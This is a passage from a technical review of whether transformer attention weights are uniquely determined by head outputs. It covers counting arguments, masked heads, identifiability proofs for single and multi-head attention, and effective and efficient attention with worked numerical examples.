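| 512 | 228,864 | 28,608 | 33 |

The last column shows where the postulate has some support. For 128 tokens and values of size 64, keys of size 38 give 38 × 217 = 8,246 dimensions, 54 more than the 8,192 conditions. Keys of size 37 give 37 × 218 = 8,066, so the count no longer guarantees that alternatives exist. As texts get longer, the cut-off falls towards half the value size. Keys of size 32 or less never leave a surplus, because d_k(2n − 1 − d_k) is less than 64n. For encoders with smaller keys, the count is therefore a better argument for identifiability than the random test.

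Having at least as many conditions as unknowns still does not prove that the attention weights are unique. Some conditions may be redundant, and even independent conditions can have several separate solutions. For example, if two tokens have the same value vector, then at any key size, swapping their keys swaps their weights in every row without changing any output.

The count also gives only the number of directions in which the weights can move, not how far they can move. All the weights in a 4,032-dimensional family could look nearly the same to a reader. Measuring how far they can move would require tracing the family with a trained model's actual keys and values, which the random test did not do.

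### The effect of a causal mask

The table describes encoders, in which every token attends to the whole text. A model that generates text doesn't use the scores for later tokens, so those entries in the score matrix can take whatever values keep the rank low. This weakens the key constraint and, for texts of up to 2d_k + 1 tokens, removes it for all but a negligible set of weights.

To see why, shift the keys so that the first one is zero, and let the keys of the next d_k tokens be the unit vectors. Each entry of a query then sets the score of one of these d_k tokens, so the required scores determine the query of every later token. Each later key must give the right score with its own token's query and with the query of every token after it. In a text of at most 2d_k + 1 tokens, this gives at most d_k equations for the key's d_k entries, and these equations generically have a solution.

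With keys of size 64, a masked head can therefore produce practically any weights on a text of up to 129 tokens. At 128 tokens, 2,016 undetermined numbers remain with or without the key constraint. At 512 tokens, the constraint reduces the undetermined numbers from 100,128 to 26,592. Each key after the 65th adds 64 free directions, except for the last 63 keys, each of which fewer than 64 tokens can attend to. Those 63 keys add 2,016 in total, which gives 384 × 64 + 2,016 = 26,592. For a language model of this kind, the objection has no effect on short texts and a large effect on long ones, but it doesn't make the weights unique in either case.

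### Texts longer than the model is wide

These counts assume that each token's query and key can be set freely, even though a head uses the same query matrix and key matrix for all tokens. The assumption is harmless if the token vectors are linearly independent, because the construction of Bhojanapalli and colleagues then finds matrices that give each token exactly the desired query and key. Independence requires n ≤ d, which means at most 512 tokens in the base transformer and 768 in BERT-base. BERT's maximum of 512 tokens is within this limit, so at full length the keys leave 28,608 of the 228,864 undetermined numbers, or one eighth.

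In a longer text, some token vectors are combinations of others, and so are their queries and keys. All the scores then depend on the product of the query and key matrices, a d × d matrix of rank at most d_k. The set of such matrices has dimension d_k(2d − d_k) for any number of tokens, which is 64 × 960 = 61,440 for the base transformer. Each additional token still adds 64 conditions, so in an unmasked head the surplus falls by 64 per token once the text has more than 513 tokens, and it reaches zero at 960.

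This reverses the pattern of the null-space theorem, in which every additional token makes the weights less determined. With shared matrices, a long enough text adds more constraints than freedom. The length required depends on the model's width. For Muse Glimmer, which has a width of 6,656 and heads of size 128, the count guarantees that alternative weights exist only up to roughly 13,000 tokens, about a tenth of the full context. Beyond that length, counting can't determine whether the weights are unique.

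### Holding the keys fixed

The alternatives built above depend on changing the keys. Suppose instead that the keys stay as the model computed them, and only one token's query may vary. The alternatives are then the weights the head would have given this token if its query had been different. Each row is a separate problem with d_k unknowns and d_v conditions, however long the text is.

Moving the query slightly in some direction changes each token's score in proportion to its key's component in that direction. The softmax turns this into a change in weight equal to the token's current weight times the difference between its key and the average key in that direction, divided by √d_k. Multiplying these changes by the value vectors and summing gives the derivative of the output, which is the covariance of values and keys, computed with the attention weights as probabilities, divided by √d_k.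 Li and Wang (2026), in *Jeva*, derive this formula for a model that chooses among listed options, with a learned temperature in place of √d_k.

If the d_v × d_k covariance matrix has rank d_k, every small change in the query changes the output, so the weights are locally unique. In a standard head the matrix is 64 × 64 and generically has full rank once the text has more than 64 tokens. With the keys fixed, a token in a text of 10,000 tokens therefore generically has locally unique weights, even though the output alone would leave thousands of the weights in its row undetermined.

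*Echo* (2026) proves that the rank of the derivative is at most the smallest of d_v, d_k and n − 1. Full rank is therefore impossible when the values have fewer dimensions than the keys. It is also impossible when the keys have 64 dimensions and the text has 64 tokens or fewer, but this second limit does not make the weights less identifiable, because some changes to the query then leave every weight unchanged.

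The same paper gives a bound on the derivative that is proportional to 1 − m, where m is the largest weight, so the derivative shrinks towards zero as m approaches 1. If a head gives one token 99 percent of its weight, its output may therefore change very little when its query changes. This makes the query hard to recover from a noisy output. The weights may still be recoverable, because they also change very little with the query.

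Even when the weights are locally unique, a distant query can give the same output. With the keys 0, 1 and 2 again but the values 0, 1 and 0, the queries log 2 and −log 2 give the weights (1/7, 2/7, 4/7) and (4/7, 2/7, 1/7), and both give the output 2/7. The covariance has full rank at both queries because it is nonzero, so each set of weights is locally unique, but the two sets would lead a reader to opposite conclusions about which outer token matters more. At the query 0, the output reaches its maximum of 1/3 and the covariance is zero. No other query gives 1/3, so the weights there are unique, and full rank is therefore not necessary for uniqueness.

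This can't happen if the keys are a linear function of the values. In the simplest case they are equal, and the head's output is the average key. *Don't Read Everything* (2026) uses the fact that the average key is the gradient, with respect to the query, of the logarithm of the softmax's denominator. (The scores here are dot products without the division by √d_k.) The second derivative of that function is the covariance of the keys with themselves, which is never negative in any direction, so the function is convex. When keys and values differ, the covariance between them need not be symmetric, as Li and Wang point out, and the output is then generally not the gradient of any function.

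Convexity implies that two queries with the same output also have the same attention weights. As the query moves in a straight line from one to the other, the output's component along that line changes at a rate equal to the variance of the keys' components along it, so the output's component never decreases. If the two outputs are equal, the variance must be zero all the way, so every key has the same component along the line. Every score then changes by the same amount between the two queries, which leaves the weights unchanged. The same argument works for keys that are some other linear function of the values, after rewriting each score as a dot product with the value vector.

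The function is not strictly convex, as *On the Properties of the Softmax Function with Application in Game Theory* (2017) notes for the log-sum-exp function behind it, so two different queries can give the same output. But *Can a Learner Regret Using a No-Regret Algorithm?* (2026) states that the softmax is flat only when all scores change by the same amount. That change never affects the weights, so only the query can be ambiguous.

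Among all distributions with a given average, the one with the highest entropy, meaning the most evenly spread, has the same exponential form as these weights, a standard result that *The Score Kalman Filter* (2026) restates. With the values 0, 1 and 2 and the output 10/7, the most even weights are (1/7, 2/7, 4/7), which are the ones that the keys 0, 1 and 2 produce. By the null-space theorem, other weights, such as (1/21, 10/21, 10/21), give the same output, but no query can produce them with those keys.

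Whether the keys are a linear function of the values depends on the text and on the value matrix. On a text of up to 65 tokens, value vectors of size 64 are generically affinely independent, so any set of keys is a linear function of them plus a constant, which cancels in the softmax. On longer texts, the keys in a standard head are generally not such a function, because the key and value matrices each keep only 64 of the 512 dimensions of a token's vector, and generally not the same ones. An invertible value matrix as wide as the model would preserve all the information in the token's vector, so the keys would be a linear function of the values on every text.

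## Proofs from the whole function: when all inputs together fix the weights

Many sets of attention weights often give the same head output on one text, and the keys rule out only some of them. The head's outputs on other texts can rule out the rest, because a head uses the same learned matrices for every text.

In the earlier example with three tokens whose values are 0, 1 and 2, the first token's output is 1 if its weights are (0.2, 0.6, 0.2), but also if they are (0.4, 0.2, 0.4). In a head without position encodings, deleting the third token doesn't change the scores of the other two, so their weights keep the same ratio. If the first set is right, that ratio is 1 : 3, the weights become 0.25 and 0.75, and the output is 0.75. With the second set, the ratio is 2 : 1 and the output is about 0.33. We can therefore tell which set is right from the output on the shorter text.

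Deleting the second token instead gives an output of 1, so the first and third tokens have equal weights. The three weights are therefore in the ratio 1 : 3 : 1, and since they sum to one, they are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. This works for a text of any length, with one output for each pair of tokens. If both tokens in a pair have the same value, their output is the same whatever the ratio of their weights. Adding a third token with a different value solves this, because its share of the weight depends on the weights of the other two.

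### Two tokens are enough for one head

Henry and colleagues proved the general result for a single softmax head. Let W be the d × d product of the query and key matrices, including the factor 1/√d_k, so that the score of token b for the query of token a is aᵀWb. Let V be the product of the value matrix and the output projection. If V is not zero, then for any fixed length of at least two tokens, no other W and V give the same outputs on all texts of that length. If V is zero, the output is always zero, so W could be anything.

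The proof starts with texts whose tokens are all equal. Any weighted average of identical vectors is that same vector, so when every token is a, the output is Va whatever the attention weights are. The outputs on these texts therefore determine V.

Texts with unequal tokens then determine W. In a text with the tokens a and b, let p be the weight that a's row puts on b. The output for a is Va + p · V(b − a), and since V is known, one can solve for p whenever Va and Vb differ. The logarithm of p/(1 − p) equals the difference between the two scores, aᵀW(b − a). If a is the i-th unit vector and b is a plus the j-th unit vector, this difference is the entry of W in row i and column j.

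For example, suppose tokens are single numbers. If the text 1, 1 gives the output 2, then V = 2. If the text 1, 2 gives the output 3.5 for its first token, then that token's weight on the second is p = 0.75, and the score difference, which equals W here, is log 3, or about 1.10. W then determines the weights on every other text. On the text 0, 1, 2, the middle token's scores are 0, 1.10 and 2.20, so its weights are 1/13, 3/13 and 9/13. Its output is 42/13, but that output alone would not determine the weights, because a range of other weights would also produce it.

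*Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues, 2026) turns this kind of argument into a procedure for someone who can choose the inputs but sees only one output number per text, computed from the last token. The procedure recovers the values from single-token texts, then W one column at a time from two-token texts. It needs d + d² texts, which is 262,656 for the base transformer's width of 512. Because W has rank at most d_k, a randomized version can use fewer texts, in proportion to d_k · d.

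The softmax is essential here. Most of the paper by Henry and colleagues is about "lightning" attention, which uses the raw scores as weights, so doubling W and halving V leaves the function unchanged. A second ambiguity arises when both matrices have rank 1. The score of token x then contains a factor k · x and its value contains a factor v · x, where k and v are fixed vectors, and these factors enter the output only as a product. Exchanging k and v therefore gives the same function with different weights. With a softmax, the exponential applies to k · x but not to v · x, so exchanging the two vectors no longer gives the same function.

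### Several heads

On a single text, a change in one head can cancel a change in another. *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* (Tran, Vo and colleagues, 2024) proved that if heads with different query-key matrices add up to zero on every text of every length, all their value maps must be zero.

The uniqueness proof starts with two layers that compute the same function, so the heads of the first minus the heads of the second add up to zero on every text. A head can then cancel only with a head in the other layer that has the same query-key matrix and value map, so both layers contain the same heads, possibly in a different order. Tran and colleagues assume that the heads within a layer have different query-key matrices and that the matrices have the highest rank their shape allows. Both assumptions hold for all but a negligible set of parameters.

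With several heads, two-token texts are no longer enough. Suppose two heads have the same value map but opposite query-key matrices, W and −W. If the first head gives the other token a weight of 0.75, the second gives it 0.25, and the two weights add up to 1 whatever W is. Because the heads share a value map, the layer's output depends only on this sum, so two-token texts give no information about W. Repeating the first token makes the sum depend on W. The other token's weight becomes 3/5 in one head and 1/7 in the other, which add up to 0.74, whereas W = 0 would give 1/3 + 1/3 = 0.67.

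Kim and Kim (2026) proved in *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* that three-token texts are enough to fix the weights for any number of heads, even if one sees only a single number computed from the last token's output. Their proof uses texts with two copies of one token and a third token that differs from it by t times some direction. Each head's contribution then varies with t in proportion to eˢᵗ/(2 + eˢᵗ), where s depends on the head's query-key matrix. For complex t, functions with different s become infinite at different points, so no combination of them can cancel everywhere.

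This result also resolves an apparent contradiction with Bhattamishra and colleagues' earlier statement that the parameters of multi-head attention are not identifiable in general, even from the whole function. Heads with the same query-key matrix have the same attention weights on every text, and only the sum of their value maps affects the output. Kim and Kim merge such heads and show that the merged heads are unique. The value maps of the original heads remain ambiguous, but their attention weights are determined unless the value maps add up to zero. In that case, the heads have no effect on any output, and their weights could be anything.

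### Parameters that can change while the weights stay the same

The separate query and key matrices are still ambiguous, because a matching change in the keys can cancel a change of basis in the queries. For example, a query (1, 2) and a key (3, 1) have the dot product 5. Adding the second entry of every query to its first, and subtracting the first entry of every key from its second, gives (3, 2) and (3, −2), whose dot product is still 5, so no attention weight changes. A single entry of a key vector therefore has no meaning independent of the basis.

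*Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) gives the share of parameters that this freedom makes redundant. When the head sizes add up to the model's width, the share is 1/(2H) for a layer with H heads. In the base transformer, each head has 64² = 4,096 redundant parameters in its query and key matrices and another 4,096 in its value and output matrices. Together they make up one sixteenth of the head's 131,072 parameters.

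One of the paper's experiments used this freedom while training a small language model. Resetting the query and key matrices every 200 steps to a standard form with the same product had little effect on the training loss over 5,000 steps.

Bias terms can be redundant too. A bias added to every key shifts all scores in a row equally, so it has no effect in a head without rotary encodings. Since the weights sum to one, a bias added to every value adds a constant vector to the output, and only the sum of that vector and the layer's output bias matters.

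Position encodings can change the amount of redundancy. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) extends the multi-head theorem to the two most common types. The position vectors that the original transformer adds to its tokens leave the redundancy unchanged, because the theorem allows any vectors as tokens and adding known vectors only relabels the inputs.

Rotary encodings rotate the queries and keys, so each score contains a rotation between the query matrix and the key matrix that depends on the distance between the two tokens. A change of basis cancels only if applying it before or after each of these rotations gives the same result. Only changes that rotate and scale each pair of entries separately meet this condition. For a head of size 64, this reduces the freedom in the queries and keys from 4,096 numbers to 64.

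Sharing keys between heads reduces the redundancy further. Llama 2 70B has 64 query heads of size 128 in each layer but only 8 sets of keys. Heads that share a set must use the same change of basis, which lowers the number of redundant query and key parameters per layer from 1,048,576 to 131,072. The model's rotary encodings lower it again, to 1,024. In all these cases, equal functions still imply equal attention weights under generic conditions.

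### Recovering the layers of a deep network in order

In a network with several attention layers, one can also change the basis of the vectors that one layer passes to the next and undo the change in the next layer's matrices. Henry and colleagues remove this freedom by moving all the value maps to the end of the network. Projecting and averaging give the same result in either order, so each layer can average unprojected vectors if its query-key matrix absorbs the projections of the earlier layers. This leaves one effective query-key matrix per layer, M₁, M₂ and so on, and a single value map L. These matrices determine the attention weights in every layer.

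Henry and colleagues conjectured that the function of a deep softmax network generically determines these effective matrices. They tested this numerically on two-layer networks with texts of three tokens and vectors of 3 to 10 entries. At random parameters, they counted the independent directions in which the outputs on 250 random texts could move, and the count always matched the conjecture. This is evidence against continuous families of alternatives, but it can't exclude isolated ones. If an even function such as exp(s²) replaced the exponential, M and −M would give the same function, and counting directions would not reveal this.

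In October 2026, Konda proved the conjecture for softmax and for any positive, one-to-one function with a convergent power series used in its place. The proof covers any number of layers with one head each. It requires that L is not zero and that no layer before the last has a skew-symmetric effective matrix (Mᵀ = −M). It needs the outputs only on a region of inputs, which can be arbitrarily small.

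As with a single head, texts of identical tokens reveal L first. Konda then uses tokens that differ only slightly, such as m + εz and m − εz for a small number ε. A softmax layer gives these two tokens slightly different weights, which moves their mean by an amount proportional to ε². It also reduces the distance between them to an amount proportional to ε³. Because the second layer starts from this smaller distance, it moves the mean by an amount proportional to ε⁶, and the third layer moves it by an amount proportional to ε¹⁸.

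The part of the output proportional to ε² therefore depends only on L and the first layer, so one can recover M₁ from it. Given M₁, one can calculate the first layer's exact contribution, including all its higher powers of ε, and subtract it. The lowest power left is ε⁶, from which one can recover M₂, and the procedure continues to the last layer.

A small example shows how fast the effects shrink. Let tokens be single numbers, let every M and L equal 1, and start with the tokens 1.1 and 0.9. The first layer turns them into about 1.0110 and 1.0090, which moves their mean by 0.01 and reduces the distance between them from 0.2 to 0.002. The second layer moves the mean by about 10⁻⁶, and the third by about 10⁻¹⁸, which is too small to register in double-precision arithmetic.

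### When a layer hides the ones after it

If the first layer's query-key matrix is zero, all its scores are equal, and the layer replaces every token with the average of the whole text. The later layers then receive identical tokens and change them only through their value maps. Their query-key matrices have no effect on any output, so even exact outputs for every input cannot determine them.

A skew-symmetric matrix can have the same effect. In a text of two tokens, it gives both tokens the same row of weights and therefore the same output. With three or more tokens that don't lie on a line, the outputs can still differ. Konda showed that for texts of at least three tokens, in a two-layer softmax network with a nonzero L, only a zero matrix in the first layer hides the second layer. The question is still open for deeper networks in which some layers are skew-symmetric and others are not.

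Collapse of this kind makes the parameters of the later layers impossible to identify, but their attention weights on these texts are still unique. Identical tokens have identical keys, so each later layer spreads its attention evenly over the text, whatever its query-key matrix is.

### How precise the outputs must be

Near a collapse, the later layers have some effect, but it may be extremely small. Konda calculated how fast it vanishes when all query and key matrices are multiplied by the same small factor t. The effect of a small change in a layer's query and key parameters is proportional to t in the first layer, t⁵ in the second, t¹⁷ in the third and t⁵³ in the fourth. Halving the matrices therefore halves the effect in the first layer but divides it by about 9 × 10¹⁵ in the fourth. A 110-digit calculation for a four-layer network agreed with all four exponents to within 0.0023.

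In a three-layer network with 96 parameters, 44 independent directions of parameter change had no effect on the output because they only changed the basis. The other 52 did affect it, but a standard double-precision calculation with small matrices detected only 40 of them. The effects of the remaining 12, all in the third layer, were below the usual cutoff for rounding errors. So a parameter that seems to have no effect on the output may be redundant, or its effect may be too small to measure.

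Konda's noise test, in which the relative error rose from 0.5 percent to 131 percent, involved a milder case because the only unknown was a single number used for both the query and the key in the second layer.

Poor estimates of the query-key matrix matter less if one only wants the attention weights on the same text. In the example with the tokens 1.1 and 0.9, the second layer's weights for the first token are about 0.5005 and 0.4995, and doubling M₂ would change them only to about 0.501 and 0.499. A query-key matrix that barely affects the output on such a text also barely affects the weights there. Poor estimates matter more if one uses the recovered matrices to predict the weights on other texts, where the tokens may be further apart.

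Even a single head is hard to recover when its weights are close to 0 or 1. Bhattamishra and colleagues' procedure converts each weight p back into a score, which multiplies a small error in the weight by 1/(p(1 − p)). This factor is about 5 for a weight of 0.75 and about 10,000 for a weight of 0.9999. They therefore choose inputs that keep the weights away from 0 and 1. If the parameters are bounded and the value vector is bounded away from zero, the number of texts needed is still proportional to d², and the required output precision grows only moderately with d and the desired accuracy.

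They also extended the method to a model that returns only a yes or no. Varying the input until the answer flips locates a point where the hidden output crosses its threshold, and each such point gives an equation for the parameters. Under somewhat stronger assumptions, labels on enough well-chosen texts recover W and the values approximately, even though a single label gives little information about them.

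When a model has several heads, only the sum of their outputs is observable. Kim and Kim separate the heads by using texts with one odd token and m copies of another. If a head gives the odd token three times the weight of a single copy, the odd token's weight is 3/(m + 3), which falls from 0.75 to 0.6 and then 0.5 as m goes from 1 to 3. If a head gives it a third of the weight of a copy, its weight falls from 0.25 to 0.14 and then 0.1. The total output is a mixture of such curves, one for each head, and its values for m = 1 to 2H are enough to separate all H of them.

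The separated curves come in no particular order, so Kim and Kim must work out which belong to the same head. They test the sum of two directions, because the score for the sum equals the sum of the two scores only when all three scores come from the same head. The procedure takes 4Hd² − 2H + 1 texts of at most 2H + 1 tokens. For eight heads and a width of 512, that is 8,388,593 texts of up to 17 tokens, about four times the number of parameters it recovers.

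With outputs accurate to 180 digits, the procedure recovered every head in every test. Kim and Kim then rounded the outputs to double precision, which keeps about 16 digits, and counted a run as successful if the total parameter error was below 0.01.

| Numbers per token | Heads | Successful runs out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 99 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 0 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 |

These models are tiny, so the procedure is far from usable on a real transformer layer. Some of the difficulty is unavoidable, because two heads with almost the same query-key matrix are almost impossible to tell apart. But the procedure uses only one number per text, whereas a real layer outputs hundreds of numbers for every token. The failures therefore don't show that a real layer's heads are equally hard to separate when its full output is visible.

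### What the proofs leave out

None of these theorems covers a complete transformer. The results of Henry and colleagues, Konda, and both papers led by Tran cover attention alone, and Konda's model has only one head per layer and no mask. The procedures of Bhattamishra and colleagues and of Kim and Kim also apply to masked heads, because they rely only on observations of the last token, which attends to the whole text with or without a mask.

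A skip connection, which adds a layer's input to its output, makes no difference for a single attention layer, because one can subtract the known input. In a deep network, skip connections let tokens keep a copy of their original vectors, so the tokens don't collapse towards each other in the same way, and the effects of successive layers no longer separate into ε², ε⁶ and ε¹⁸. This should make later layers easier to detect, but it also means Konda's proof does not apply. Henry and colleagues expect uniqueness to hold with skip connections too, at least for attention without a softmax, but have not proved it.

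Layer normalisation, which rescales each token's vector to a standard size, creates new ambiguities. If it directly follows the attention layer, with no skip connection, doubling all the output projections has almost no effect on anything later. The value maps are then no longer unique, although the attention weights are unchanged. For a block with attention, normalisation and a feed-forward network, the 2024 paper by Tran and colleagues lists parameter changes that preserve the function but doesn't prove that the list is complete.

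Feed-forward networks are a separate obstacle. *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have proved that the function determines the parameters, up to known symmetries, for networks with sigmoid or tanh units. The question is still open for the widely used ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

One can sometimes bypass the feed-forward network. Bhattamishra and colleagues feed a one-layer transformer a text X, then X with every token vector negated. Each attention score is a product of two token vectors, so the attention weights don't change, but the attention output changes sign. For a ReLU unit without a bias, the output for input z minus the output for −z is z, so subtracting the two results leaves a linear function of the attention output. Kim and Kim use the same method for several heads.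 The method fails if the units have biases or the model has further layers.

Tran and colleagues (2026) note that there is no complete account of which parameters give the same function in deep networks with several heads per layer. Konda later proved one, but only for deep networks with a single head per layer. The theorems also compare only networks that compute exactly the same function. Separately trained models usually compute functions that differ at least slightly, so the theorems do not imply that their attention patterns are similar.

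Most of the proofs also allow any vector as a token, whereas a language model accepts only the tokens in its vocabulary. Konda's argument relies on tokens that differ by arbitrarily small amounts, which no vocabulary provides. The method of comparing pairs of tokens does not, so texts made of ordinary words are enough to determine the weights of a single head without position encodings.

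## Removing the part of the weights that has no effect

Sets of attention weights that give the same head output on a text differ only by vectors in the left null space of T. Brunner and colleagues therefore proposed subtracting from each row of weights its component in that space. The remainder, which they call effective attention, gives the same output as the original row and is the same for every set of weights with that output.

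### Computing effective attention

Sun and Marasović (2021) wrote out the procedure in *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*. It starts with the singular value decomposition T = UΣWᵀ. The n columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors, and each has a singular value. The columns whose singular value is zero span the left null space. For each of these columns, one takes its dot product with a row of attention weights, multiplies the column by that number, and subtracts the result from the row.

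With the values 0, 1 and 2, only one column has a nonzero singular value, and it points in the direction (0, 1, 2), so effective attention is always a multiple of (0, 1, 2). The weights (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) both give the output 1, so their effective attention is the same, (0, 0.2, 0.4).

These entries sum to 0.6 because the part removed from the first row, (0.2, 0.4, −0.2), sums to 0.4. Entries can also be negative. If two tokens have the values 1 and −1 and the weights 0.8 and 0.2, the output is 0.6 and the effective attention is (0.3, −0.3). Entries can't be larger than 1, contrary to a warning by Sun and Marasović, because a row of weights has length at most 1 and removing a perpendicular part never makes a vector longer.

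Brunner and colleagues knew that effective attention need not be a probability distribution. They considered removing only changes that keep the sum of the weights fixed, but found the result hard to interpret, because the null space of T alone determines which part of the weights affects the output. They also thought the signs of the effective weights might carry useful information.

Effective attention can therefore alter weights that were already unique. For example, the weights (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) are unique for the values (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), yet the effective attention is (0, 0.05, 0.05). The procedure removes the first token's weight because its value is zero, even though changing that weight would require changing another.

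### What it looked like in BERT

Brunner and colleagues computed effective attention for BERT on Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens. Its correlation with raw attention was 1 for passages shorter than 64 tokens, where the null space contains only the zero vector, and fell as passages got longer.

They also averaged the attention that different kinds of tokens receive in each layer. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues had found in *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019) that heads in the middle layers give a lot of weight to the separator token, which follows each passage in BERT's input. Clark's group suspected that heads attend to it when they have nothing useful to add. The peak on the separator disappeared in effective attention, as did a sharp peak on punctuation in the last layers.

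Some of the shrinkage of peaks depends only on the rank of T and the number of tokens n. Suppose a head gives one token all its weight. The projection keeps part of that weight on the token and puts positive or negative amounts on others. Averaged over all the tokens of a text, the part that stays equals the rank of T divided by n. For a head of size 64, that is half the weight at 128 tokens and an eighth at 512. For a global head of Muse Glimmer at full context, it is about a thousandth. Effective attention on a long text would look flat even if every value vector were equally important. At 128 tokens, though, this effect would only roughly halve a typical peak, so the separator's value vectors must be unusual in some way.

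In one head of the fourth layer, Brunner and colleagues looked at a passage about children of military families. Raw attention concentrated on the special tokens and near the diagonal. In effective attention, the highest weight off the diagonal linked the verb "make" to a "them" 48 positions away that refers to the same people as the verb's object. They cautioned against reading too much into one example.

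In a larger test, Sun and Marasović fine-tuned BERT-base with ordinary attention on five English tasks from the GLUE benchmark, then used effective attention for the analysis. A small image classifier, trained on 400 matrices that Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues labelled for *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (2019), sorted 1,000 attention matrices by their visual pattern. Vertical stripes mean that most tokens attend to the same few positions, usually special tokens. Blocks mean that tokens attend broadly within their own sentence.

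| Task | Vertical, raw | Vertical, effective | Block, raw | Block, effective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE (entailment) | 27.9% | 11.5% | 4.5% | 32.6% |
| MRPC (paraphrase) | 31.8% | 13.0% | 3.4% | 25.5% |
| QNLI (question answering) | 27.9% | 5.1% | 4.7% | 29.3% |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 17.6% | 14.6% | 38.5% | 33.8% |
| STS-B (similarity) | 35.5% | 13.6% | 4.0% | 36.0% |

Sun and Marasović conclude that effective attention gives less weight to the special tokens and more to features of the task. In the last layer, the separator no longer dominated in any task but SST-2, and nouns, verbs and pronouns apparently gained weight. The classification token, whose final vector BERT uses for its prediction, kept its weight, unlike in Brunner and colleagues' example. The analysis took about twice as long as with raw attention, because each of the 144 heads needs its own decomposition for every text.

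The MRPC result is hard to reconcile with the theory. Brunner and colleagues report that texts in the MRPC development set have 26 to 92 tokens, with an average of 58. For texts of up to 64 tokens, effective attention should be identical to raw attention, so many of the MRPC matrices should not have changed. Yet the share of vertical patterns fell by more than half.

The most likely explanation is padding. Software often fills short texts up to a fixed length, here 128, and masks the extra positions. But these positions still have value vectors, and the decomposition may have included them. For example, a one-token text with the value 1 has a single weight of 1. If we add a masked position with the same value, the projection turns the weights (1, 0) into (0.5, 0.5), which puts half the weight on a position that the head can't attend to. If this happened in the experiment, some of the differences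 in the table come from padding rather than from weights that the output doesn't determine.

### Efficient attention and its negative weights

Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, object that a mixture with negative weights is hard to interpret. They propose efficient attention, which removes only the part of the weights that affects neither the output nor the sum of the weights. To compute it, one adds a column of ones to T and projects each row of weights onto the column space of the enlarged matrix.

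One advantage of removing this part is that each row still sums to one. The weights (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) from the earlier example also stay the same, because no allowed change exists. With the values 0, 1 and 2, the weights (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) both become (1/3, 1/3, 1/3).

Naim and Asher also wrongly claim to prove that efficient attention never has negative entries, which would make every row a probability distribution. One counterexample again uses the values 0, 1 and 2, with the weights (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) and the output 0.03. The allowed changes to the weights are the multiples of (1, −2, 1). The dot product of the weights with this vector is 0.97, and the vector's squared length is 6, so removing the part that has no effect means subtracting 0.97/6, or about 0.162, times (1, −2, 1). The result is about (0.818, 0.333, −0.152), which sums to one and still gives the output 0.333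 − 0.303 = 0.03, but its last entry is negative.

The error in the proof is in an induction on the number of tokens. The claim is true for two tokens. If their values differ, the weights don't change, and if the values are equal, each token gets a weight of one half. To go from n tokens to n + 1, Naim and Asher write the last entry in terms of the others and apply the result for n tokens to the remaining n entries. That result assumes that the n entries of efficient attention sum to one, that the n removed entries sum to zero, and that the two vectors are orthogonal.

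All three conditions hold for the full row but generally fail when an entry is missing. In the example, the first two entries of efficient attention sum to 1.152, and the first two removed entries, 0.162 and −0.323, sum to −0.162. The dot product of the two shortened lists is about 0.025 instead of zero.

Negative entries are probably common on long texts. Suppose a head of size 64 puts nearly all its weight on one of 512 tokens, and the value vectors are random. Removing the part with no effect leaves about 13 percent of the weight on that token. The other 511 entries average 0.0017 but typically differ from that average by about 0.015, so nearly half of them are negative. Trained value vectors are not random, but the method could produce many negative entries with them too.

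The error does not affect the preserved outputs and sums, so it does not undermine the comparisons of predictions in Naim and Asher's classifier experiments. But they also compare efficient attention matrices using a distance between probability distributions, and that distance has no standard meaning when the matrices have negative entries.

### The shortest vector is a convention

For the weights (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), effective attention is (0, 0.006, 0.012). The first token has 98 percent of the weight, but its effective attention is zero because its value is zero. Its efficient attention is 0.818. Effective and efficient attention both reproduce the output exactly, so we can't use the output to decide which is the better account.

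Effective attention is the shortest vector that gives the observed output when negative entries are allowed. Efficient attention is the shortest such vector whose entries sum to one, which makes it the closest to uniform weights. Naim and Asher note that efficient attention is fairly even and suggest that this may explain why classifiers often work well with uniform weights. But some of that evenness comes from the definition, regardless of what the classifier does.

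Other rules would also pick a unique answer. One is to choose the most even weights, meaning those with the highest entropy, which are always positive and sum to one. In the example they are about (0.971, 0.028, 0.001). Nothing in the model favours any of these rules.

The example also shows how a projection can exaggerate the ambiguity. All non-negative weights that sum to one and give the output 0.03 lie between (0.97, 0.03, 0) and (0.985, 0, 0.015). The weights are therefore not strictly identifiable, but the output restricts the first token's weight to a range 1.5 percentage points wide. Both projections fall far outside this range.

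Sun and Marasović defend effective attention as "more pertinent to the model output by design". They are right that the removed part has no effect on the output, and that the remainder contains nothing from the null space. But the weights can be split in many ways into a part that gives the output and a part that has no effect on it. For instance, (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) is the sum of (0, 1, 0), which gives the output 1, and (0.2, −0.4, 0.2), which gives 0. Effective attention comes from the only split in which the two parts are at right angles, but the head's computation does not use angles between rows of weights.

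A projection therefore summarises the output in terms of the value vectors. If two rows of effective attention from the same head and text differ, their outputs differ too, whereas different rows of raw attention can give the same output. But the summary adds no information about the queries and keys beyond what is in the output, and the weights the head computed can't be recovered from it.

### Using the size of the value vectors

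In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) took a simpler approach. They multiplied each attention weight by the norm of the token's row in T, so a token with a large weight but a tiny value vector counts for little, however long the text is.

In a test on 992 Wikipedia sequences, BERT's attention weights and vector lengths partly cancelled for special tokens. The rank correlation between the two was −0.69 for the separator, −0.34 for the classification token and −0.25 for commas and periods, compared with −0.06 for all other tokens. Common words also had shorter vectors but did not get noticeably lower weights. The cancellation supports the idea that heads use the separator to add almost nothing, and explains the mechanism more directly than a projection does.

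The norm-based scores also agreed with human annotations better than the raw weights did. In a German-to-English translation model, Kobayashi and colleagues matched each target word to the source word with the highest score and compared the pairs with those annotations. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8 percent with raw weights and 25.0 percent with the norm-based scores. Two dedicated alignment programs had error rates of 28.4 and 21.0 percent.

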